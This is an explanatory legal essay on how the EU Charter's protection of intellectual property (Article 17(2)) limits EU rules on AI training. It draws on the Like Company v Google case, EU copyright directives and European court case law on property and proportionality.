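# How the fundamental right to intellectual property constrains AI regulation in the European Union

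## How AI training meets copyright and the Charter

Copyright gives the author of a text, a picture or a song the power to decide who may copy it. In many countries that power rests on an ordinary statute, and the legislature can narrow it by passing another one. The European Union also protects it as a fundamental right. Article 17(2) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has bound the EU's institutions since 2009, reads: "Intellectual property shall be protected." The Charter ranks above EU legislation, and a law that breaches it is invalid.

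A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learns from enormous quantities of text. Much of that text is under copyright, and developers have mostly taken it from the web without asking the rightholders, the people and companies that hold copyright or a related right. Several EU laws now apply to this practice, and publishers, musicians and AI companies are in court over what those laws allow. Article 17(2) of the Charter may limit how far such laws can favour developers.

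### One news story, from website to chatbot

Like Company, which owns balatonkornyeke.hu, a Hungarian site about Lake Balaton, sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles. The case became the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company relies on advertising and has no paywall. As its example, Like Company offered a story the site ran on 21 July 2023 about a singer named Kozsó who wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at the lake.

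Nobody has shown that Google trained its models on this story. The steps through training therefore describe what happens to an article that ends up in a training set, while the final retrieval step concerns the story itself.

The first step is collection, in which a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, requests a page from the publisher's server and saves what comes back. The saved file is a copy in the ordinary sense, and EU law defines copying very broadly. The main rule is in the InfoSoc Directive (Directive 2001/29/EC), which harmonises authors' main rights across the EU, including control over copying and over making works available online, and lists the exceptions that member states may allow. Article 2 contains the reproduction right, the exclusive right to authorise or forbid copying. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the judges on the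 Like Company case, quotes its wording, which covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" reproduction, in whole or in part.

In *Infopaq*, a case about a Danish company that scanned newspapers and kept snippets around search words, the Court of Justice held that copying just eleven words can amount to reproduction if they express the author's originality. The InfoSoc Directive exempts certain temporary copies, so a person who reads an article on a phone does not infringe copyright, even though the phone has to copy the page to show it.

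The developer then strips out menus and advertisements, discards duplicates and stores the remaining text in a dataset. This copy lasts whether or not anybody trains a model on it. One of the main German rulings on AI and copyright, from the Hamburg appeal court, concerned LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photograph while building a dataset. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court expressly confined its reasoning to the steps before training and left open the question of training generative models.

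In training, software cuts the article into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into numbers. At every position in the text, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software compares that prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to make that token more likely. The computer has to hold the article in memory during this process. For that reason, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues in *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that training normally involves reproduction, even if the developer keeps no permanent copy. He leaves open whether the calculations on tokens count as a further copy.

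Hacker argues that training requires a temporary copy of each work, which is then converted into numbers, and that developers overlook this copy when they compare training to reading, which needs no licence. Szpunar also concluded that using protected works to train language models involves reproduction. If so, training needs either the rightholder's permission or a legal exception.

Developers rely on an exception in the CDSM Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/790), which updated EU copyright law for the online market. The exception permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. The directive also gave press publishers a new right over the online use of their publications, and Like Company invokes this right rather than copyright. Hacker and Szpunar think the mining exception covers the training of language models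 as a rule. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, think it does not, because in their view a generative model imitates its material instead of analysing it.

Copies of training data can remain in a model after the developer deletes the dataset. Stober and Dornis, a computer scientist and a lawyer, distinguish memorisation, the storage of particular training examples in a model's weights, from regurgitation, the near-verbatim appearance of such an example in the output. Regurgitation is good evidence of memorisation, but a model can memorise a text and never produce it, because extracting the text takes the right prompt. Stober and Dornis report experiments in which researchers prompted language models with excerpts from the models' training data. Within a family of models, larger ones memorised two to five times more than smaller ones. Models were also more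 likely to reproduce text that occurred many times in the data, and longer prompts made extraction far easier. These findings suggest that a model is more likely to memorise a famous song lyric repeated on thousands of sites than a local story about dolphins that may appear on only one.

Courts disagree about whether model weights that can reproduce a song lyric contain a copy of it. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, describes a Munich judgment against Suno, an AI music generation company. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy, and found that memorisation in the model was itself an infringement in Germany. A UK court had reached the opposite conclusion in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. In *Probabilistic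 “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US judges to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, but unsatisfying as policy.

If the model is a copy, a company that hosts it in Germany is copying there, even if it did all the training in California. However, the Munich judgment comes from a court of first instance, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on whether a model is a copy.

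Retrieval is separate from training and begins when a user asks a question. Chatbots such as Gemini can look up web pages to help answer it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The system finds a relevant article and places its text next to the user's question, and the model composes an answer from both. The model's weights do not change. Copies may arise when the system fetches the article and when it displays an answer that reuses the article's wording.

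Szpunar proposed a test for this stage, reported in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The publisher's right protects an article's form of expression, but anyone may report the facts. Whether a chatbot infringes depends on how it accessed the article, for instance by circumventing a paywall, and on whether its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. If answers do this systematically, the provider generally also infringes the publisher's separate right to make its articles available to the public.

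The infringement claim over the dolphin story seems weak under this test. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the story, Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and reported that critics feared for the animals and the environment. Rijo notes that none of this was in the article. Hacker wrote in 2025 that Gemini reproduced substantial portions of the protected content, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) refers to a text "partially identical" to the website's, but Szpunar thought the example probably did not infringe.

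### Which law prevails, and who decides

The dispute moved from Budapest to the Court of Justice because of how EU law is layered. The Charter and the treaties between the member states have equal legal force and are at the top. The laws that the EU's legislature makes rank below them. The European Commission proposes these laws, and both the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must approve them.

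Such a law is usually a regulation or a directive. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state achieves by adjusting its own statutes. The InfoSoc and CDSM Directives therefore apply to a Hungarian publisher through Hungarian law. Where national law conflicts with EU law, national courts must apply EU law. The Charter also binds member states whenever they implement EU law, so a parliament turning a directive into a statute must respect Article 17(2).

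Stober and Dornis describe the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, as primarily a product-safety law, but it also places copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including publishers' refusals to allow mining, and publish a summary of their training content. The Act does not settle what counts as a copy. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, notes that the Act's definitions apply only within the Act and that EU intellectual property law has no AI-specific definitions. Judges have to use wording from 2001 to decide whether a trained model reproduces a song.

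The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what EU law means and whether it is valid. Cases like this one reach it through a preliminary reference, in which a national court pauses its proceedings and sends questions to the Court. The national court then decides the dispute in line with the answers. Other national courts facing the same issue must also follow them, so a dispute over one Hungarian website can settle the law in all 27 member states.

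In many cases, an Advocate General, an independent officer of the Court, gives an opinion proposing a solution before the judges decide. The judges often agree but need not. The Court received the questions in Like Company in April 2025 and heard the parties in March 2026. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the judges are now deliberating.

His discussion of training deserves less weight than the rest of his opinion. He advised the Court to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles and because, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed training for completeness, but warned that some of his views on such matters were only provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will not rule on training in this case, and his remarks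 on it will remain the reasoning of one respected lawyer.

The Court applies the Charter to EU laws in two ways. It can declare a law invalid, as it did in 2014 with the Data Retention Directive, which required telephone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications. The Court found that the directive breached the Charter rights to privacy and data protection. More often, the Court leaves the law in force and interprets it in light of the Charter, which can make an exception narrower or wider than its text alone suggests.

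### What a fundamental right could forbid

Suppose the EU legislature let any AI developer copy any published work for training, without paying authors or allowing them to refuse. In a country where copyright is purely statutory, a majority in parliament would be enough to pass such a law. Authors could campaign for its repeal, and foreign governments could complain that it breaches a copyright treaty, but authors could not challenge it as a breach of a fundamental right. In the EU, the law could be struck down even if Parliament had passed it. An author could sue a developer in a national court and argue that the exception breaches Article 17(2) of the Charter. If the court shared that doubt, it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

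It is much less clear whether the author would win. The Charter allows the legislature to limit rights on certain conditions, and Article 17(2) is so brief that much depends on how the Court reads it. The Charter could bar the EU from many AI policies that a country with purely statutory copyright may adopt, or from almost none.

The EU is reviewing the CDSM Directive, and Hacker sets out several things it might do. It could require developers to get consent before any commercial mining. It could require consent only for some uses, such as general-purpose models or entertainment, and for others, such as medicine, keep the present rule that mining is lawful unless the rightholder has objected. Or it could make developers pay a royalty or levy, which he prefers. If the Charter permits all of these, the choice is political, and lobbying, votes and economic policy will settle it. If the Charter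 rules out the present arrangement, or rules out replacing consent with a levy, the legislature cannot choose that option unless the Charter is amended.

Many of the arguments that lawyers make in this debate are political. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinationals, mostly from outside Europe, sell AI as a service while creators still lack a fair share of the revenue. That may well be a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the Charter requires or forbids anything. Likewise, EU law lets publishers object to text and data mining, but this does not prove that Article 17(2) required it, because publishers are influential and the legislature might have given them that power anyway. Better evidence of a legal constraint would be a measure that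 the legislature wanted but could not adopt, or a judgment in which the Charter changed the result.

Other people besides rightholders also have claims under the Charter. A chatbot's users can invoke freedom of expression and information (Article 11), a university that trains a model can invoke freedom of scientific research (Article 13), and Google can invoke the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16). Szpunar argued that his reading struck a fair balance between the rights and interests at issue, and the press release shows that he wanted to avoid giving publishers a monopoly over the news itself. These rights can also constrain the legislature. If the EU banned all training on protected works without a licence, even by universities, a laboratory could challenge the ban before the EU courts in Luxembourg.

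## What Article 17(2) of the Charter protects

The five-word English clause provides that intellectual property "shall be protected", while the French and German versions use the present tense. One could read the present tense as a description of existing law and "shall" as an order to legislators. Griffiths and McDonagh (2013), in *Fundamental Rights and European IP Law*, reject both readings in their pure form. A charter of rights is an odd place for a statement of fact, and an order to maximise protection would clash with a body of EU law that regularly limits rightholders' interests in favour of the public's. They follow the legal scholar Christophe Geiger, who thinks the clause confirms that intellectual property is a kind of property covered by the general property guarantee.

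Article 17(1) gives everyone the right to own, use, dispose of and bequeath lawfully acquired possessions. The state may deprive people of possessions only in the public interest, under conditions laid down by law, and in return for fair compensation paid in good time. It may also regulate the use of possessions so far as the general interest requires, but the text does not mention compensation for such regulation.

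The drafters' official Explanations, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 17*, support Geiger's view. They describe intellectual property as "one aspect of the right of property", list literary and artistic property, patents, trade marks and associated rights, and state that the guarantees of paragraph 1 apply to it "as appropriate". The Explanations are not law, but the Charter requires courts to give them due regard. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves unclear how those guarantees apply to intellectual property. A novelist whose book a developer copies still has the book and the copyright, unlike a farmer whose land the state takes, so it is less obvious what would count as deprivation.

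The Explanations justify the Charter's separate mention of intellectual property by its growing importance and the amount of EU legislation about it. Sganga (2021), in *Multilevel Constitutionalism and the Propertisation of EU Copyright*, finds this unsatisfying because it describes the field without explaining why a right in it should be fundamental. Most national constitutions in the EU do not mention intellectual property, though Sweden's provides that authors own the rights to their works "in accordance with rules laid down in law". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects an author's moral and material interests. Strowel, in *Copyright strengthened by the Court of Justice interpretation of Article 17(2)*, points out that the Charter leaves out the moral interests, such as being named as author. In his view, the property framing makes it easier for companies to invoke the right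 and weakens its tie to the person who created the work.

### The Budweiser case

The Explanations trace Article 17 to Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty outside the EU system with its own court in Strasbourg. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, it has the same meaning and scope, although EU law may protect people more generously. The Strasbourg court's case law therefore sets the minimum level of protection under Article 17.

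Protocol 1 guarantees the peaceful enjoyment of "possessions" and does not mention intellectual property. In *Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal* (2007), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights settled whether "possessions" include intellectual property. The American brewer had applied in 1981 to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal. Its Czech rival Budějovický Budvar objected, and in 2001 the Portuguese Supreme Court ruled for Budvar based on a 1986 treaty protecting Czech product names. Anheuser-Busch complained that Portugal had taken its property.

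The Strasbourg court held that Protocol 1 covers intellectual property as such, including Anheuser-Busch's pending application, which the company could have sold or licensed. Anheuser-Busch still lost by fifteen votes to two because the Portuguese courts had heard both sides on a difficult point of domestic law. The Strasbourg court intervenes in such disputes only if the outcome is arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable.

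The court also repeated that Protocol 1 protects only existing possessions. Future income counts only if it has already been earned or is definitely payable. Copyright arises without registration, so a published novel is a possession from the start. The licence fees that its author hopes to collect from AI companies do not count, although a court might consider their loss when it assesses how severely a law affects the copyright itself.

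### What the Court of Justice has drawn from the clause

In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for authors, asked a court to make an internet provider filter its customers' traffic for pirated files. The filter would have covered all communications indefinitely, at the provider's expense. The Court of Justice ruled against the filter. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court found nothing in the wording of Article 17(2) to suggest that the right to intellectual property is inviolable or needs absolute protection. Courts have to weigh it against other fundamental rights.

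*Cofemel* (2019) concerned jeans and T-shirts that the fashion company G-Star accused a Portuguese competitor of copying. The Court accepted that Article 17(2) entitles the subject matter of intellectual property to protection, but held that different kinds of subject matter need not get the same protection. A garment's eye-catching look was not enough for copyright, even if design law might cover it. The EU legislature can therefore protect some kinds of subject matter more strongly than others. It gave press publishers a two-year right over online uses, while authors' copyright lasts for seventy years after their death.

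The Court of Justice's judgment in *Luksan v van der Let* (2012) gives the most support to a strong reading of Article 17(2). Martin Luksan directed a film and assigned his rights to the producer, but kept some, including those for online distribution and pay TV. The producer put the film online anyway and assigned the pay-TV rights to somebody else, relying on an Austrian statute that gave the exploitation rights in a film directly to its producer. The Court held that EU directives give those rights to the director, and that a national law denying them to him would be "tantamount to depriving him" of lawfully acquired property.

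The Court in *Luksan* did not rule out every law that takes copyright away from an author. The Charter was the last of its three grounds. The first two were that Austria could no longer legislate against EU rules in this field and that its statute defeated the directive's aim. Sganga calls the Charter's role in the case "cosmetic". Luksan had lawfully acquired his right only because the directives had given it to him. The Court was telling a member state to respect a right that the EU had created, so it had no reason to ask whether the EU could have withheld it. The Court also let Austria presume that directors transfer their exploitation rights to the producer, as long as a director could agree otherwise.

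### Four different claims

Arguments about Article 17(2) often slide between four claims:

1. The EU must have intellectual property rights of some kind.
2. The state may not confiscate rights that people already hold.
3. The legislature may not narrow the scope of those rights.
4. The state must help rightholders enforce them.

The duty to have intellectual property is untested because no EU legislature has tried to abolish intellectual property. The words "shall be protected" would mean very little if Parliament and the Council could repeal all copyright. The Strasbourg cases don't help much because they protect existing possessions, and a writer has no possession in a book not yet written. The argument for the duty therefore has to rest on the Charter's wording. After *Cofemel*, the duty looks like one to maintain some system of protection, with the details left to the legislature.

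The ban on confiscation has the firmest support in both the text and the cases. Griffiths and McDonagh describe *Balan v Moldova* (2008), in which the state had put a photographer's picture on its identity cards without paying him. He won compensation for use up to March 1999. The state kept using the picture until May 2000, but the Moldovan courts refused him further compensation because he had not asked them to prohibit future use. The Strasbourg court found a breach. Balan kept his copyright throughout, so a state can violate the property right by using a work without payment as well as by cancelling the copyright. But Moldovan law supported Balan's claim, and a statute that openly permitted the use would raise a harder question.

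Confiscation is also a narrow category. Griffiths and McDonagh explain that the European Court of Human Rights finds a deprivation only where the state extinguishes all the owner's rights, or interferes so severely that the owner has effectively lost the property. Even then, they add, compensation need not always match market value.

Article 17(2) does not absolutely bar legislators from reducing copyright protection, and this is the point that matters most for AI training. During a British consultation on widening copyright exceptions, the Motion Picture Association reminded the government that "copyright is a fundamental right". Griffiths and McDonagh agree, but they reject the implication that the right cannot be narrowed. Shortening the term of copyright or adding an exception would interfere with existing possessions, so the legislature would have to justify the change under the Charter's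 conditions for limiting rights. But they think a court would probably treat the change as regulation of use, where legislators have wide discretion. Strowel also treats exceptions as regulation of use, but he treats compulsory licences, which force rightholders to accept payment in place of a veto, as deprivation. This distinction is a little strange, because an unpaid exception leaves the author worse off than a paid licence does.

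The leading case on enforcement is the European Court of Human Rights' *Safarov v. Azerbaijan* (2022). Rafig Safarov had written a book on the ethnic history of the Irevan Governorate. A youth organisation put an electronic version on its website without asking or paying him, and readers had downloaded it 417 times by the time he found out. The organisation took it down at his request. He sued for damages, but three levels of Azerbaijani courts rejected his claim, citing exceptions for private copying and libraries and a rule about reselling physical copies.

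The Strasbourg judges found that the national courts had not explained how any of these provisions could apply. The private copying exception, for instance, covered a single copy made by an individual for personal use, but the defendant was an organisation publishing to the world. The court found a violation and, according to ECHRCaseLaw, awarded €5,000. *Europe's Human Rights Court rules for the first time on a breach* describes this as the first such finding for a copyright holder in a private dispute.

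*Safarov* would help an author whose national court accepted an AI developer's defence without checking whether the exception applied to the facts. It would help much less in challenging the exception itself, because the applicant had not complained that Azerbaijani law gave authors too little protection, and the judges stressed that legislatures have wide discretion when they weigh competing private interests.

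The Court of Justice has been more demanding on enforcement. In *Coty Germany* (2015), a German rule let banks refuse to name the holder of an account linked to the sale of counterfeit goods. The Court found the rule incompatible with the rights to intellectual property and to an effective remedy. Sganga objects that the Court introduced a remedy German law did not provide. The Charter does seem to have changed the result here, but the Court applied it against a national rule on evidence, and the case leaves open how far the EU may narrow copyright.

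### Facts, styles, databases and machine-made images

Article 17(2) covers only existing possessions, so it protects only what ordinary law already recognises as intellectual property. Griffiths and McDonagh give the example of a perfume maker in a country whose copyright law has never covered scents. The company could not use Article 17(2) to demand copyright protection for its scents.

Article 17(2) does not protect facts, such as the dolphin news that Like Company published or the information in a government's reports. When a German newspaper published classified army reports on operations in Afghanistan, the state sued for copyright infringement. Strowel notes that in *Funke Medien* (2019) the Court of Justice expressed doubt that the reports were copyright works at all. If they were not, Article 17(2) did not protect them.

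Article 17(2) does not protect an artist's style either, which artists may well find unfair. Copyright attaches to particular works, so an illustrator can object to copies of her drawings in a training set but does not own her style of drawing. A model that imitates her style may ruin her business without infringing her property rights. The EU could create a right in style, but Article 17(2) does not require it to.

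Since 1996 EU law has given the maker of a database a fifteen-year right if obtaining, checking or presenting the contents took substantial investment, even if no creativity was involved. This right is separate from copyright, which may protect the photographs in a picture agency's archive as well as their selection and arrangement. Strowel includes the database right in his list of rights that the Charter protects. So a right that the EU created for economic reasons now has fundamental status, and abolishing it for existing databases would need a justification, even though the EU needed none to decide against creating it. Letting existing rights expire at the end of their term would avoid most of this problem.

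An image made by a model is a harder case. EU copyright requires the author's own intellectual creation, which lawyers generally take to mean free and creative choices by a human being. If somebody types a short prompt and takes what comes out, there is probably no copyright for the Charter to protect. Somebody who reworks the image extensively may own what they added. Strowel's point about companies does not change this, because a company can buy an author's copyright only if one exists. He does suggest that assets created by contract can qualify for protection under Article 17(2), and AI providers' terms of service often assign any rights in the output to the user. But such a contract binds the provider and does not let the user stop strangers from copying the image.

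### Does calling it property strengthen copyright?

Griffiths and McDonagh think Article 17(2) does little more than stop arbitrary decisions and require fair procedures, leaving legislators otherwise free to serve the general interest. They worry that legislators will think it restricts them more than it does. Alexander Peukert, a German scholar they cite, sees a larger danger in a "self-sufficient property logic" under which more protection is always better and nobody has to show what it achieves.

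Strowel thinks the Court's references to Article 17(2) have strengthened copyright, although the Court has not made it absolute. One of his examples is *Renckoff* (2018), about a photograph of Córdoba that a pupil used in work posted on a school website. The photographer had licensed it only to a travel site. The Court held that letting the school post it freely would upset the balance between the photographer's rights under Article 17(2) and users' rights. Strowel complains that the Court hardly explained why.

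Sganga reads the same line of cases differently. She argues that the Court cites Article 17(2) to treat copyright as a right that must be balanced against others, but draws no consequence from its being property. In cases about farms or factories, the Court says that property has a social function, meaning that owners must accept limits that serve the community, often without compensation. It had almost never said this in copyright cases up to 2021. Sganga concludes that treating copyright fully as property would make it easier to limit.

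Her best evidence comes from national courts. The German Constitutional Court has treated copyright as property since 1971, and in 2016 it relied partly on copyright's social function to side with a hip-hop producer who had sampled two seconds of another band's track. The Spanish Supreme Court drew on similar ideas in 2012 when it rejected a claim over the snippets in Google's search results. The French evidence is more mixed. In 2006 the Constitutional Council treated a duty to reveal technical information about copy protection as expropriation without compensation, so rightholders can also use the property label to resist regulation. In 2014 the Council upheld a scheme for digitising out-of-print books without each author's prior consent. The Court of Justice later found the scheme contrary to an ordinary EU directive, which gave authors protection they had not received from the constitutional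 guarantee of property.

Sganga has shown that copyright need not be absolute just because it is property. Whether property status would make copyright weaker than it is today depends on whether the Court of Justice applies its social-function case law to intellectual property, and the word "social" does not appear in Article 17. The 1971 German judgment suggests a result somewhere in between. The statute at issue let publishers include protected works in school and church collections without permission or payment. The judges accepted that authors could not veto this use, because property serves the public as well as its owner. But Strowel recounts that they also held that the same guarantee of property entitled the authors to be paid.

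## When a law may limit the right

The EU legislature may narrow copyright only under the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter, which apply to limits on every Charter right. A limit must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it serves a public interest recognised by the EU or protects other people's rights, and goes no further than necessary.

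EU law protects a record producer's rights in a sound recording for seventy years after its release. Suppose Parliament and the Council shorten this term to sixty years for both old and new recordings, effective 1 January 2030, so that archives and small labels can reissue old music sooner. Article 17(2) covers related rights such as these as well as copyright, so producers could challenge the cut.

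### A basis in law

When a bar or other public place plays a record, EU law entitles the performers and the record producer to share a fee. Ireland's statute denied the performers' share to most musicians from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) unless they lived or had recorded there, and the producer kept the whole fee. In *Recorded Artists Actors Performers* (*RAAP*, 2020), the Court of Justice held that Ireland could not exclude these musicians in this way.

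The Irish rule had a reasonable basis. The United States had limited its own promise to pay such fees under the relevant treaty, so European musicians stood to earn less in America than Americans did in Europe. The Court agreed that the treaty did not oblige the EU to pay Americans in full, and that preserving fair conditions in the music business could justify a limit. But Article 17(2) protects the fee, and a law that limits a Charter right must itself define the limit clearly and precisely. An American performer could not tell from the US treaty notice how much of the Irish fee she would lose. The Court added that only the EU legislature could set the limit, because the EU had harmonised the right to the fee.

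The Court applied the same reasoning to copyright in *Kwantum v Vitra* (2024). Vitra, a Swiss company, holds the rights to a dining chair by the American designers Charles and Ray Eames. It sued Kwantum, a chain of shops in the Netherlands and Belgium, for selling a similar chair. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, a country may refuse copyright to a foreign design if the design's home country protects it only under design law. The Dutch Supreme Court asked whether member states could still apply that clause to American furniture.

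In *Kwantum*, the Court of Justice held that member states could not use reciprocity rules to limit copyright in works from outside the EU. The InfoSoc Directive covers any original work for which somebody seeks protection in the EU, wherever it comes from. The EU legislature had included reciprocity rules in EU law on the length of copyright and on artists' resale royalties, but not in the InfoSoc Directive, and the Court held that only the legislature could add one. Rosati (2025), in *The unavoidable CJEU Kwantum judgment*, notes that member states used to have power over such rules and no longer do.

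It is less clear how much the Charter contributed. In *Kwantum* the Court first found that national reciprocity rules would undermine harmonisation, and only then turned to the Charter, with the words "in any event". The rule that member states must leave the matter to the EU seems to follow mainly from harmonisation. The Charter adds a requirement for a clear and precise legal basis, which would bind the EU legislature too.

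*DADA Music* (2025) supports this reading. Romania had repealed the minimum fees that radio stations owed record producers. EU law requires equitable pay for producers but leaves much of the calculation to member states, and the Court accepted a Romanian statute as a sufficient legal basis for limiting the right. So a national parliament can limit a right where EU law gives it discretion.

Member states have little room to create their own copyright exceptions for AI. Suppose Estonia wanted to attract AI companies by letting them train on any published text, even where the publisher had objected. The EU has fully harmonised the reproduction right, and in *Pelham* (2019), a case about music sampling, the Court of Justice held that a member state may not create exceptions beyond those listed in the InfoSoc Directive. Estonia could use the EU's exceptions, including those for text and data mining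 in the CDSM Directive, but it could not add a wider one. The statute would fail on this ground before a court considered its economic purpose.

A state also cannot avoid the problem by transferring the right to somebody else. Wolters Kluwer's *A bittersweet symphony for the Belgian National Orchestra* describes a Belgian royal decree that assigned the orchestra musicians' rights without their consent, which the Court held in March 2025 to be a breach of EU copyright law.

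An Estonian author who sued an AI company might still have trouble, because a directive binds states, and one private party generally cannot use it against another to set aside a national statute. The Court made this point in *DADA Music*, a dispute between producers and radio stations. Estonian judges would have to try to read the exception in line with EU law. If its wording made that impossible, the European Commission could sue Estonia, but AI companies might benefit from the unlawful exception for some years.

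An exception adopted by the EU itself could fail the clarity requirement if it were very vague. For example, a clause that permitted "reasonable" copying for AI would leave authors unsure which uses of their work they could no longer prevent. But EU copyright law already has loosely defined exceptions, such as the one for parody, so the Court would probably tolerate some vagueness.

The sixty-year term for recordings easily meets this condition. The EU has harmonised the length of producers' rights, so the EU legislature is the right body to change it, and the length is clearly stated. If Ireland alone cut the term to sixty years, its law would not meet the condition, because a single member state cannot change a harmonised term.

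### The essence of the right

Lawyers disagree about what follows when a law invades the essence of a right. *The Essence of Intellectual Property Rights Under Article 17(2)* (Husovec, 2019) sets out two theories. On the absolute theory, a court strikes down any law that invades the essence, however much good the law does. On the relative theory, such an invasion is only a very serious interference, which a strong enough reason can still justify, so the word "essence" adds little beyond emphasis.

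The idea comes from the German constitution of 1949. Some scholars see the absolute theory in the Court of Justice's privacy cases, especially *Schrems* (2015), in which the Court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Husovec thinks even the general case law is inconclusive, and he finds no support for the absolute theory in intellectual property cases.

Husovec's evidence includes a 1988 case about Volvo spare parts. The Court called Volvo's power to stop others from making its body panels the "very subject-matter" of its design right, but accepted that competition law could restrict how Volvo used that power. Husovec concludes that the Court uses such phrases to identify the main features of a right as the legislature designed it. He thinks judges should closely examine a law that limits those features, but that the legislature can redesign the right,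 or even abolish it if the abolition meets the Charter's other conditions.

In *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01, 2002), tobacco companies challenged an EU directive that reserved much of each cigarette packet for health warnings and banned descriptions such as "mild", even where the word was part of a trade mark. The Court held that the directive left the substance of trade mark rights intact, because manufacturers could still distinguish their products by other signs. Similarly, in *Planta Tabak* (2019), it held that a later labelling restriction did not deprive owners of their property, because they could still use the affected marks in other ways, for instance in wholesale trade.

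Tobacco companies made the most direct argument for the absolute theory before the High Court in London in 2016. Britain had imposed standardised packaging, which left the brand name on the packet but removed most of the packet's visual appeal. The companies argued that this impaired the essence of their trade marks and was therefore unlawful even if it was proportionate. Mr Justice Green called the result "legal nonsense". He could not see how a measure that was suitable, necessary and fair to both sides could still be unlawful. He also doubted that the Charter gave every right a core that no law may limit when the European Convention did not.

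Some protections, most obviously human dignity, should arguably hold whatever the benefits of breaking them. Husovec (2020), in *The fundamental right to property and the protection of investment*, accepts this for dignity and for access to a court. He worries about extending it to other rights, because each core that no law may limit takes a choice away from elected parliaments. It is hard to see why the look of a cigarette packet should belong to such a core.

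Because Green thought the law was unclear, he also tested the packaging rules on the assumption that the right has a core that no law may limit. The companies still lost, and the appeal judges agreed with him on the main point. A trade mark entitles its owner to stop competitors from using a sign, but not to use the sign on the market however the owner likes. Standardised packaging left the power to stop competitors intact.

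For the same reason, the tobacco cases are a poor guide to copyright exceptions. An exception takes away part of the owner's power to stop others. A legislature could not defend a broad exception, such as one allowing training without consent, simply by arguing that authors can still sell their books.

If the Court ever recognised an untouchable core, Husovec suggests it should look to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which all EU states have ratified. The Covenant gives authors a right to benefit from their moral and material interests in their work. It protects only human creators and does not require copyright in its present form. The Slovak Constitutional Court has read a similar clause in its own constitution as a duty to secure certain material conditions for creators, through copyright or other means. On this approach, the guaranteed core would protect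 a novelist but not a company that merely invested in her work.

Record producers are mostly investors of this kind, so under Husovec's suggestion their right might have no essence for a law to violate. Even if it had one, cutting the term from seventy years to sixty would hardly violate it, because producers could still license their recordings, refuse permission and sue for sixty years.

### Proportionality and the legislature's discretion

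To test proportionality, a court identifies the law's aim, then considers whether the law can advance that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden on the owner is reasonable. In *DADA Music*, Romania's law had left producers with fees based on the stations' revenue alone. The Court thought this could serve the law's purpose because it took account of what local stations could afford. The fairness of the burden depended on whether the remaining pay reflected the music's economic value to broadcasters, which the Court left to the Romanian judges to decide.

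Courts apply these steps leniently when a legislature has made an economic choice. In *British American Tobacco*, the Court of Justice said that the legislature has broad discretion where it must make political, economic and social choices and assess complex facts, and that the Court would strike down a measure in such an area only if it was manifestly inappropriate to its aim. In property cases, the European Court of Human Rights likewise accepts a legislature's judgment of the public interest unless that judgment is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It has done so even where a law forced one private owner to transfer property to another.

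The legislature's discretion has limits, as the Court of Justice showed when it invalidated the Data Retention Directive, but that directive interfered with the privacy of almost everyone who used a telephone. Peukert (2013), in *The Fundamental Right to (Intellectual) Property and the Discretion of the Legislature*, knew of no judgment in which a court had found intellectual property protection too weak to meet the constitutional minimum.

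A producer's chances depend heavily on when the recording was made. The table shows what the cut to sixty years would cost the owners of three recordings, assuming each recording earns the same amount every year and its owner discounts future income at 5 per cent a year.

| Year of release | Protection now lasts until the end of | With a sixty-year term | Share of remaining value lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
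| 1965 | 2035 | ends at once | all of it |
| 2000 | 2070 | 2060 | about 10% |
| 2030 | 2100 | 2090 | about 2% |

The recording from 2030 is the easy case because nobody owns rights in it when the law takes effect, so the law takes nothing away. Peukert argues that the legislature then needs only objective reasons for its new policy, and could even stop protecting whole categories of subject matter on this basis. Husovec agrees that changes applying only to the future are largely unproblematic, unless the Court comes to recognise a guaranteed minimum of protection.

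The legislature has to justify shortening the term for the recording from 2000, because doing so interferes with an existing possession. It has a plausible aim, which a shorter term would clearly advance. Producers would propose a milder measure, such as ending protection early only for recordings they had let go out of print. The legislature could reply that checking the availability of every recording would be expensive, and that archives need a rule they can apply without asking. Given the legislature's discretion and a loss of about a tenth, a court would probably uphold the law.

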